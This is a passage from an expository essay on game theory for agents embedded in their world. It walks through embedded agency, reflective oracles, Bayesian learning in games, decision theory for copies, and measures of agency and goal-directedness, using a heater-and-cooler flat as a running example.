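The behavioural account seems sufficient for predicting how a group will respond to interventions that have already been tested. The richer account matters more for bargaining with the group. An electricity company could offer the landlord a discount for leaving both devices off, and the landlord could accept and keep the agreement. The device lover can't accept an offer, so the company would have to persuade A and B separately, and each would still gain by switching on alone.

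## Game theory for agents that are part of the world they model

So far, someone outside the flat has listed the tenants' options and their consequences. A tenant working out their own best response has to do this from inside the flat, so their model of the flat must include themselves and a flatmate who is also modelling it. Game theorists usually avoid this problem by giving every player a finished payoff table, which leaves open how a player could work out the table themselves.

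### Agents inside their own world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he doesn't have to think about his own brain, because his brain isn't part of the game. Emmy is inside the world she wants to change. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like her embedded, and list four ways in which they differ from Alexei:

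- They have no clearly defined inputs and outputs.
- They are smaller than their world, so they can't store a complete model of it.
- They can think about themselves and change themselves.
- They consist of the same kinds of parts as everything around them.

Most theories of rational choice describe an agent that is separate from the world it models. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is not itself computable, so the environments it considers don't include any that contain a second AIXI.

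Demski and Garrabrant complain that game theorists handle several agents in one world by dividing the world into agents and everything else, then treating the agents in a special way. Without that division, every part of a game has to be reconsidered. The other players become ordinary parts of the environment, which an agent has to predict as it would predict the weather. Payoffs become harder to define, since people care about things like comfort, which don't appear in a description of particles. The meaning of "available policies" is also no longer obvious, because an agent is a physical system that will do one particular thing.

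### What a fixed program could have done

The five-and-ten problem shows how serious this last difficulty is. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and wants as much money as possible. The agent is a program that knows its own source code and the rules of its world, which pays out whichever amount the program outputs. The program works like this:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I output 5, I get x, and if I output 10, I get y".
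2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

If the search is long enough, the program takes the $5 instead of the $10 we would expect. Consider the statement "if I output 5, I get 5, and if I output 10, I get 0". If the program found a proof of this statement, it would output 5 and get 5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the program would not have output 10. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the program can prove this fact about itself. By Löb's theorem, any statement with this property is provable, so a long enough search finds the proof and the program outputs 5.

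A different program could look for a proof of any such statement, whichever note has the higher payoff, and act on the first proof it finds. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10 in this simple world because the sensible proof is very short. It can still go wrong in a more complicated world, because the misleading proof doesn't get much longer as the world becomes harder to predict.

Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem. They usually calculate how likely a result is, given an action, by dividing the probability that both happen by the probability of the action. If an agent is certain that it won't take an action, this gives zero divided by zero. If it is slightly uncertain, the calculation works but can still give a bad answer. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot that would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It concludes that going right would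 be a disaster, since it would be malfunctioning, and so it always goes left.

Another option is to make the agent try each action at random now and then, so that it learns what each one leads to. This often works, but the results of a random action can differ from those of a habit. Suppose an employer can predict what kind of person a security guard is. A guard who steals once, at random, may get away with it, but the employer won't hire one who steals as a matter of policy.

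Philosophers also disagree about what counts as an option. Mullen (2018) proposes that a person's options are typically the decisions they are certain they can make. This works for a person choosing between two banknotes, but a program that has already proved which note it will take seems to have only one option.

The five-and-ten problem is easy for an outside observer, who can imagine putting a different program into the same world. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this requires a description of the world with a slot for the agent, and that creating the slot is most of the work. Setting h to 1 in a causal model creates such a slot, but the modeller must first know that h is the right variable to intervene on.

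### Two programs that predict each other

A second agent adds another difficulty, even if we know where to separate an agent from the rest of the world. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices match, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code.

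In matching pennies, neither choice is stable when each player can predict the other. If the matcher is going to play heads, the mismatcher predicts this and plays tails. But the matcher predicts that and plays tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. The same argument rules out tails. If the players are programs and each runs the other to see what it will do, neither finishes. The programs that cooperate by simulating each other avoid this by sometimes stopping early, which occasionally leads to a mistake. Giving both programs a device that can predict any program without the device doesn't help, because both programs now have it.

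Everyday predictions can also become false because people act on them. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* gives the example of an online traffic map that recommends the emptiest road. If enough drivers follow the advice, the road fills up and the map is wrong. The map can stay accurate by randomly sending drivers along different roads.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use randomness in the same way. They imagine a device called a reflective oracle, which any program can consult. It answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the oracle too. It follows three rules:

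- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers 1, meaning yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers 0, meaning no.
- If the two are exactly equal, it may give either answer, and may choose at random.

The third rule deals with paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability greater than one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. No fixed answer is correct. But if the oracle answers 1 half of the time, the program also outputs 1 half of the time. The probability is then exactly one half, the case where the third rule allows a random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows the rules for every possible question. Their proof uses an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash also used.

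### An agent built from one question

With a reflective oracle, an agent needs to ask only one question to choose between two actions. Call the actions 0 and 1, scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let U₀ and U₁ be the expected payoffs of the two actions. We write a small program E that outputs 1 with probability

(U₁ − U₀ + 1) / 2.

E outputs 1 with probability greater than one half exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than one half and uses the answer as its action. For example, suppose action 0 pays $20, counted as a payoff of 1, and action 1 pays $15, counted as 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent gets the $20. The agent never runs E or any other player's program, so it can't get stuck in a loop. An agent with more actions can compare them two at a time.

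We can now put two of these agents into Matching Pennies. Let heads be action 1, let p be the probability that the matcher plays heads, and let q be the probability that the mismatcher does. The matcher expects q from heads and 1 − q from tails, so its program E outputs 1 with probability

(q − (1 − q) + 1) / 2 = q.

The mismatcher expects 1 − p from heads and p from tails, so the same formula gives 1 − p. If q were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always tell the matcher to play heads, so p would be 1. Then 1 − p would be 0, and the oracle would tell the mismatcher to play tails, making q equal to 0, a contradiction. If q were less than 1/2, p would be 0 and q would have to be 1, again a contradiction. So q is 1/2, which means the oracle must randomise its answer to the mismatcher. It may do this only if 1 − p is also 1/2. The only consistent result is p = q = 1/2, the Nash equilibrium.

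The tenants' game needs no randomness. If we rescale the payoffs so that −16 becomes 0 and −1 becomes 1, A's program outputs 1 with probability 0.6 when the cooler is off and about 0.87 when it is on. The oracle always tells A to run the heater and, by symmetry, B to run the cooler.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows its rules for the questions they ask. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some oracle makes the agents play it. In the earlier example, the two friends would both go to football with one oracle and both go shopping with another. They coordinate because they consult the same oracle. So instead of assuming that players know which equilibrium they are in, the result assumes that they share an oracle, which doesn't seem much weaker.

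### What the modeller still has to supply

Fallenstein and colleagues present their work as a foundation for game theory in which players aren't special. This accurately describes how an agent models its co-players. A's program treats B as just another part of the world whose behaviour affects the temperature.

But the modeller still gives each agent its utility function, as a table. To calculate U₀ and U₁, the modeller also writes a version of the world in which a chosen action replaces the agent's own output. The same substitution made the five-and-ten problem look easy from outside. The program for the world takes the agents' outputs as inputs, so someone has already identified the agents. Reflective oracles show that an agent can reason about players in the same way it reasons about everything else, but they can't identify the players in an unlabelled description.

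The agents also need unlimited computing power, since they know every consequence of their beliefs. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* rules out oracles because a theory of real agents needs to be computable. A commenter on the essay says that reflective oracles rescue probability theory for embedded agents but are basically unrealistic.

### Learning how the others play

The agents described above know the code of everyone in their world, whereas real players usually have to learn how others behave. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this learning can lead to equilibrium. In their setting, players repeat a known game forever, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and always choose a best response to those beliefs. The players end up playing almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, as long as their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", which roughly means that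 everyone gives some probability to what the others will really do.

Suppose each tenant thinks that the other follows one of two policies, "always on" or "stay off until the first breach". With a discount factor of 0.9, tenant A's payoffs are:

| A's policy | B is always on | B stays off until the first breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Always on** | −50 | −46 |
| **Stay off until the first breach** | −61 | −40 |

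Let b be the probability that A gives to B being always on. Staying off lowers A's payoff by 11 if B is always on and raises it by 6 otherwise, so A stays off if 11b < 6(1 − b), or when b is below about 35%. If both tenants start with a probability below this level, they leave their devices off forever. If either starts above it, both devices soon run forever. Both outcomes are equilibria.

This works because, whatever such beliefs a tenant holds, one of the two policies the tenants already consider possible is a best response. Longer lists of policies usually lack this property. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, is added to a list much like the tenants'. A tenant who suspects that the other is copying may want to run a device for a while and then cooperate,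 and no policy on the list does this.

If we add the missing policy, the other tenant has to include it in their beliefs, so their best response may change to something that isn't on the list either. Listing every computable policy doesn't solve the problem, because a best response to beliefs about all of them is generally not computable.

Leike and colleagues found a large enough list, which contains every policy that a program can follow with the help of a reflective oracle. Such programs can work out best responses to beliefs about the whole list, so the list contains those responses too. Leike and colleagues also proved that a computer can approximate one of these oracles with a series of answers that eventually come as close as we like to the right ones, although nobody can tell when they are close enough.

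A grain of truth may not be enough if the players also have to learn the game. Leike and colleagues describe two players who don't know that they are playing Matching Pennies. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always plays heads, so the matcher wins two-thirds of the time. Each could do better by changing its routine. But each believes that any change would very probably lead to a payoff of 0 forever, so neither tries one or finds out that the belief is false.

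Thompson sampling avoids this problem. An agent picks a hypothesis about the world at random, giving likelier hypotheses a greater chance, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If every agent does this, the probability that each is playing nearly a best response approaches 1, even if none of them knew the game at the start. They may still be wrong about how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes, so the result need not be subgame perfect.

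*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2016 paper concentrated on Thompson sampling and didn't fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It supplies the proof for Bayesian players who know the game. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care mostly about the present come to play almost as if tossing fair coins. This is surprising because a player who maximises expected payoff never needs to randomise.

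Several earlier theorems seemed to rule out such a result. John Nachbar had shown that no list of policies can meet four reasonable-looking conditions at once. One condition is that for every policy that randomises, the list contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions to which the randomising policy gives at least some minimum probability. The oracle-based list doesn't meet this condition. One of its policies does the opposite of the first program in round 1, of the second program in round 2, and so on, so no deterministic policy on the list can keep imitating it.

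Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that learning fails in Matching Pennies if small random amounts are added to the payoffs. Two actions are then almost never equally good, so rational players don't randomise, and if they could predict each other, they would exploit those predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. The reply seems correct, but it means the result depends heavily on the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players share the same oracle, though they suggest the assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

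The Thompson sampling result also bears on whether a game needs a list of players, because the agents in it don't have to know how many others there are, or even that there are any. Tenant A could learn to respond well to the cooler without ever deciding that B is an agent. But Wyeth and colleagues still have to specify the players, with their actions and rewards, to state the theorem, so the list is absent only from the agents' own models.

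### Two copies of one program

All these results treat each player's choice as separate from everyone else's, which is questionable if two players run the same program. Suppose one company makes identical controllers for the heater and the cooler, and each controller receives a description of the situation from its own tenant's point of view. When it is 20 degrees outside, the two descriptions are mirror images, so controllers that don't randomise must make the same choice. Either both devices run and each tenant gets −5, or both stay off and each gets −4.

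Randomising doesn't improve on this. If the program in each controller independently runs its device with probability p, a tenant's expected payoff is −4 − 9p + 8p², which is highest at p = 0. At other outdoor temperatures the descriptions are no longer mirror images, and the same program may run one device and not the other.

Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent in this position could see itself as controlling both copies or only its own, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself. For the agent built from one question, this choice changes the outcome. If the modeller calculates U₀ and U₁ by replacing only A's output, E outputs 1 with a probability of at least 0.6, and both devices run. If the modeller replaces both outputs together, the comparison is between −5 and −4, so E outputs 1 with probability 7/15 (about 0.47), and both devices stay off. The tenants, the flat and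 the oracle are the same in both cases, which differ only in the counterfactual that the modeller wrote by hand.

John Wentworth argues in *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* that the boundary should enclose both copies. Calling a piece of code an agent is an abstraction, because it replaces the details of the calculation with a statement such as "this output maximises that objective". A good abstraction of one part of a system keeps all the information about it that is relevant to distant parts. Astronomers can treat distant stars as points because, once they know the stars' masses and positions, the swirling gas in one reveals nothing about the gas in another. Two copies of a program don't meet this condition, because even after we summarise each one as a maximiser, the details of one calculation reveal the details of the other. If we draw a single boundary around both copies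 and their shared source code, no such connection crosses it.

Wentworth admits two large problems. One is that it isn't clear why these details matter, since the temperature in the flat depends on what the controllers do, not on how they calculate it. He suggests that an agent shouldn't know in advance what it will do, in which case knowing that the calculations are similar is useful evidence that the choices will be similar. He isn't satisfied with this answer.

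The other problem is that two programs might behave the same way without sharing any code, for example because two companies found the same solution independently. The argument gives no reason to put these programs inside one boundary. Yet Demski has argued that what matters is whether there is a reason for the agents' behaviour to be correlated, and Wentworth defers to him on this.

Even if the boundary should enclose both copies, the copies need not cooperate. Wentworth says that the system inside the boundary must maximise something before we can call it an agent. If the shared program runs its device whenever the flat isn't at its owner's preferred temperature, the pair gets −5 each and isn't maximising either tenant's payoff. The argument helps us decide how many agents to look for, but we still have to examine the program to predict what it will do.

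### One's own choice as evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead treats each copy as a separate agent. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about how its environment responds to each action. An embedded Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the whole universe, each of which also predicts the agent's own actions. To evaluate an action, it works out what it would expect to observe if it learned that it had taken that action. Its own choice is then evidence about what similar agents are choosing. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory.

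Suppose A gives probability w to B running the same program, and otherwise expects the cooler to run regardless of A's choice. Suppose also that A's choice doesn't reveal which of these is true. If B is a copy, running the heater changes A's payoff from −4 to −5, a loss of 1. If B isn't a copy, it changes A's payoff from −16 to −5, a gain of 11. A therefore leaves the heater off only if w is greater than 11/12, or about 92%, which would take more than a vague sense that the other tenant is similar.

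Meulemans et al. give two reasons why agents might be similar. The agents may have a common origin, like AI systems built from the same underlying model, or they may have found similar solutions to similar problems. Wentworth's boundary doesn't capture the second kind of similarity. Meulemans et al. also prove that an agent that considers all computable universes and favours simpler ones always sees some connection between its policy and its environment, because a universe that uses one program twice has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs. But the theorem guarantees only some connection, which could be much weaker than the 92% that A needs.

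These agents don't necessarily reach a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which every agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents take the true relationships into account. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria, but converge to embedded equilibria only under further conditions.

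Their results are compatible with those of Wyeth and colleagues, whose Bayesian players hold independent beliefs about each opponent and don't treat their own choices as evidence about anyone else's. In the one-month flat, both tenants run their devices under that assumption, but two tenants who know that they run the same program can leave both devices off in an embedded equilibrium.

Embedded agents also need beliefs about their own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations together. Meulemans and colleagues explain that this agent considers only lower semicomputable hypotheses but isn't lower semicomputable itself, so its hypotheses don't include its own behaviour. They solve this problem for their own agents by extending reflective oracles, and also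 by using a new predictor that can predict universes containing programs that use it.

Another requirement, which recalls the five-and-ten problem, is that every action must have a probability above zero, so that the agent never divides by zero. Meulemans and colleagues call this a "grain of uncertainty". An agent can easily meet the requirement by giving a little weight to a universe in which everything happens at random. But this doesn't guarantee sensible answers, as we can see by applying their rule to the flat example.

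Suppose A is 99% sure that both copies always stay off, and assigns the remaining 1% to a universe in which both switches flip at random. If A learned that it had run the heater, it would conclude that it was in the random universe, where the cooler is off half the time. Running the heater is then worth (−1 − 5)/2 = −3, while leaving it off is worth about −4.03. A therefore runs the heater, although it was almost certain that it wouldn't.

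Now suppose A is 98% sure that both copies stay off, and gives 1% to both copies always running and 1% to the random universe. Running the heater is then worth about −4.33, so A leaves it off. The choice depends on how A divides the remaining 2% of its belief between two possibilities it considers very unlikely. A can't learn much from experience while it keeps the heater off, because it never sees what happens when the heater runs.

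### The causal answer

Causal decision theory, which Fallenstein and colleagues use for their agents, values an action by what it causes. It recommends that A run the heater even if B is an exact copy, because A's switch has no effect on B's. As in the original game, running the heater gets A either 3 or 11 more, depending on what B's controller does. If both devices stay off and A later finds out, A will see that running the heater would have brought −1 instead of −4.

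Gibbard and Joyce add a condition called self-ratification, which requires an action to remain the best choice once you know that you are taking it. Running the heater meets this condition. If A learns that it is running the heater, and that its copy is therefore running too, A still prefers to run it. Leaving the heater off fails, because A would then expect the cooler to be off and would want to switch the heater on. In Matching Pennies against a good predictor, neither heads nor tails meets the condition, but tossing a coin does.

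Evidential reasoning can also confuse a symptom with a cause. Suppose B is away and a faulty timer runs the cooler on humid days. Humidity also makes A feel like using the heater, but A doesn't know this and notices only that the two devices tend to run on the same days. If A treated this pattern as evidence, A would compare −5 with −4 and leave the heater off. Causal decision theory correctly recommends using the heater, because leaving it off doesn't stop the timer, and on humid days A would get −16 instead of −5.

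A defender of evidential reasoning can reply that A can notice the urge to use the heater, and that once A has taken the urge into account, the choice provides no further evidence about the timer. This reply works only if A can notice whatever is influencing it. Copies are a better case for evidential reasoning than the timer is, because the connection between two copies lies in the calculation that produces the choice, so there is no earlier symptom for A to notice and set aside. A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still deny that a correlation, however strong, gives A any control over the cooler.

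Both theories imply that a company that wants to help the tenants should install a program that leaves the devices off. This holds even for causal decision theory, because the company's choice of program causes the behaviour of both controllers. The theories differ only on how an installed controller should reason if it is free to work out its own choice. Someone modelling the flat from outside can often avoid this dispute by considering what is going to change. It makes sense to treat both controllers as one player if the company may update the shared program, but the model needs two players if a tenant may override a single switch.

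## Whether an agent is there or only a way of describing a system

The two identical controllers counted as one player or two depending on what someone was about to change. If the number of players can vary like this, it isn't obvious what would make a list of them correct. Agents might exist whether or not anyone describes them, or they might only be a convenient way to describe a system.

### Dennett's intentional stance

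*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it works as designed. We can then predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but not if someone has pumped it full of liquid helium, because it may no longer work as designed. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

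People constantly use the intentional stance on one another, and Dennett thinks it also works for clams, chess computers and even lightning, which an electrician told him always "wants" to find the best way to ground. He holds that anything whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs. Whether something has beliefs is an objective matter, but we can only find out by trying the stance and seeing how well it predicts. By the same reasoning, if astrology worked on some people, they would be "astrological systems", but as far as we know there are none.

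*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains what is objective about this. Dennett's example is a picture of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a printer got nine dots wrong, we could instead describe the bars and list the errors. The position of each error takes about 10 bits, so the list takes about 90. With enough errors the bars disappear, and describing them saves nothing. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone finds that description. Creatures with other senses might notice patterns that we miss.

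Dennett's criterion is easy to meet, and several descriptions can meet it at once. In very hot or cold weather, a model with two tenants and a model with one landlord predict the same switch positions, and both are much shorter than a full record. The criterion supports the claim that the flat contains goal-directed behaviour, but it doesn't determine how many agents there are. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stronger criterion, under which a short program should also be enough to interpret the physical system as having the pattern.

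### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A "device" explanation gives a rule for turning inputs into outputs. An "agent" explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Let M_d be the weighted average of the probabilities that the device explanations give to the observed actions, and M_g the same average for the agent explanations. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, then

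P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so physics gives a simpler account. For the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, explaining it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while explaining it as an agent takes only "it wants to win at Go". A thermostat is a borderline case because the two explanations are about equally simple.

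Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. A device would choose each move using only its previous move and what was in front of it. With 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, there are 4²⁴ possible rules, more than 10¹⁴. An agent would head for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of the triangle's moves under each kind of explanation, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

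| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the direct path to the magenta balloon, the difference gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The path that changes direction looks like an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. With fixed goals, the agent score is 92.1 and the device explanation scores better.

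When a method compares only two kinds of explanation, a high probability for one may only mean that the other did even worse. For the random path, the method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but guessing each move with probability one quarter would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either explanation.

The result also depends on which devices we consider. If they include every computer program, some will plan towards a goal, so we can redescribe any agent as a device with a description that is only a fixed amount longer. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs. This penalty doesn't apply to agents' planning, so almost anything may then look like an agent, and they suggest a further penalty on agents. They accept that the final probability depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

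### Simple choices and lucky rocks

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to identifying agents by compression. First, some systems have too few possible behaviours. If a system makes one choice between on and off, one bit describes its behaviour, and citing a goal cannot make that description shorter. Second, compression depends only on what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to plug a pipe might count as an agent whose goal is to stop the water.

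A longer recording doesn't always answer the first objection. In changing weather, with B responding as before, tenant A runs the heater whenever it is below 22.75 degrees outside. Describing A as a device that follows this rule takes only one number, while describing A as an agent takes at least two, A's ideal temperature and the running cost. The device explanation stays shorter however many days we record, so rewiring the heater once would tell us more than recording for longer.

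The second objection is weaker against Orseau and colleagues' method, because "it stays where it is" is at least as short as "it wants to block the pipe". The objection is stronger for complicated systems. Under their method, AlphaGo's network counts as an agent even though it only reacts to the current board. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the finished network isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone changed the rules of Go. But someone playing it under the usual rules should still expect it to try to win.

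### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the choice between agent and device with a score. Suppose a system chooses among n options, and we suspect that it has the utility function U. We imagine a chooser that picks option d with a probability p(d) proportional to exp(βU(d)). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β increases it picks the best option more and more reliably. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

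MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p(d) − ln(1/n)],

where the average is over what the system really does. For a series of decisions, we add up the terms. For the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the first term averages 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 and the second is ln 0.5 = −0.69, which gives the earlier score of 0.19.

Multiplying the utility function by 2 doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. A system that always does the worst thing scores as high as one that always does the best, because neither result is likely to be an accident.

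If it is 20 degrees outside every day and the cooler always runs, tenant A always runs the heater and gets the maximum score of 0.69. But a heater wired to the mains gets the same score, so the measure can't distinguish the two, which is the same problem compression has with the lucky rock. More varied weather helps separate them. If it is 14, 20 or 26 degrees outside equally often and B responds as before, A still scores 0.69, while the wired heater scores only about 0.11 because it also runs on hot days.

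MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. They computed the score once with the real goal and once with a neural network that searched for the goal that best explained the moves. The table gives the scores of the best policies as the number of squares that counted as success varied from one to four.

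| Squares that count as success | Score for the real goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real goal mostly falls as the task gets easier, because more policies succeed and success is weaker evidence that the system was trying. The score for the goal found by the search stays high because the agent heads for the nearest successful squares, so it looks as if it wants only those. Someone who used the search to fill in a game's payoffs could therefore give a player too narrow a goal and wrongly conclude that it would refuse a compromise. The search can also miss the best explanation, which is probably why the goal it finds scores lower than the real one in the first row.

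In another experiment, a policy that made a random move 10% of the time scored 2.4 for the real goal but 26.1 for the best goal found. The first score may be so low because the formula assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, while a random move can easily go over the cliff.

The measure doesn't separate means from ends. If A's switch affects A's comfort only through the temperature and the electricity bill, A scores at least as high for some goal about the temperature and the bill as for comfort. If the target variables include the system's own actions, any system that doesn't randomise gets the maximum score for some goal about those actions, so the wired heater is perfectly goal-directed towards being on. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides. A low score may just mean that the chosen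 variables leave out the system's goal.

### Agency relative to a frame

All these methods require someone to choose the variables, the possible goals or the alternatives. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a common definition, on which an agent is separate from its surroundings, originates its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to reach them. Each condition, they argue, requires a commitment from the observer, and the four commitments together make up a reference frame:

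1. A boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
2. A set of causal variables. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can find an agent with one set and none with another.
3. A principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Without one, a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
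4. A decision about which changes count as adaptation. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but it always gives the same output for the same input. We can call it adaptive or not, depending on which fact we care about.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of a reference frame to later work.

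Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems react without memory, and Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules. Only Class III systems, which change their own rules as a result of what they do, can be agents.

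This proposal seems to need a frame too. For example, a thermostat might lower its target temperature slightly whenever someone opens a window. If we treat the target as part of the thermostat's rule, the rule changes and the thermostat may belong in Class III. If we treat the target as a memory, the thermostat follows one fixed rule for updating it and belongs in Class II. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is normally another name for on/off control.

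Something can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger walking through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground, and people who correctly measure the speed relative to the same frame will agree. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, though they leave the question open. Once we have decided what to predict, the system's behaviour determines which frame succeeds. For example, the landlord model predicts that both devices are off on a 20-degree day, so if both are running, the model is wrong.

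Which list of agents is useful still depends on the observer's questions and computing power. Someone who cares only about very hot days has no reason to prefer the two tenants to the landlord. Someone with unlimited computing power could predict what happens in the flat from its particles without mentioning agents, but the rest of us need shorter descriptions. If the agents are people, Rubinstein would add that their own view of the situation matters too. But how well a list of agents answers a given question is a fact about the system, although several lists may do equally well, so "arbitrary" seems too strong to me. Kagan and colleagues' worry applies mainly to that word.

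### One flat, several Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, give an exact way to compare some of these choices. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that gives the world resulting from each pair. We can write it as a table, with the agent choosing the row and the environment determining the column. For tenant A, with the temperature as the result, the table is:

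| | Cooler off | Cooler on |
|---|---|---|
| **Heater off** | 20 | 18 |
| **Heater on** | 22 | 20 |

The landlord's table lists the same four temperatures in a single column, with one row for each combination of switches. The landlord therefore picks a single cell of the original table, whereas a tenant picks only a row.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* uses such tables to define what an agent can do. An agent can ensure a result if some row contains only worlds with that result. Tenant A can ensure at least 20 degrees by running the heater, and at most 20 by leaving it off, but neither choice ensures exactly 20. The landlord can ensure exactly 20 degrees in two ways.

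An agent controls a result if it can both ensure and prevent that result. By this definition, tenant A controls the heater but nothing about the temperature. For example, running the heater ensures at least 20 degrees, but leaving it off doesn't prevent that, because the cooler may be off too.

If A sees the cooler before choosing, A's table gains two rows. Copying the cooler gives 20 degrees in both columns, and doing the opposite gives 22 or 18. A can now either ensure or prevent exactly 20 degrees, which previously only the landlord could do.

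Moving B's switch from the landlord's options to the environment turns the landlord's frame into that of the tenant, A. Garrabrant and colleagues call A a "multiplicative subagent" of the landlord. If an agent commits itself to fewer options, its frame loses some rows, and the result is an "additive subagent". Abel and colleagues do not yet have such rules for moving between their reference frames.

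We can't use Cartesian frames to find out who lives in the flat, because they assume that the agent can freely choose among its options. We could swap the rows and columns and treat the cooler as the agent, or write two rows for a heater that is wired to the mains. The 2021 version doesn't include probabilities and leaves a full treatment of utility to later work. We can use a frame to work out what follows from a choice of boundary, but we need other evidence to make that choice.

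### A checklist for a derived game

Someone who has derived a game from a lower-level model can test it with four questions:

1. Does the game predict the effects of new interventions? The modeller should keep some interventions aside and not use them to build the game. Changes in the weather, for example, didn't expose the imaginary person who enjoys running the devices, but a higher electricity price did.
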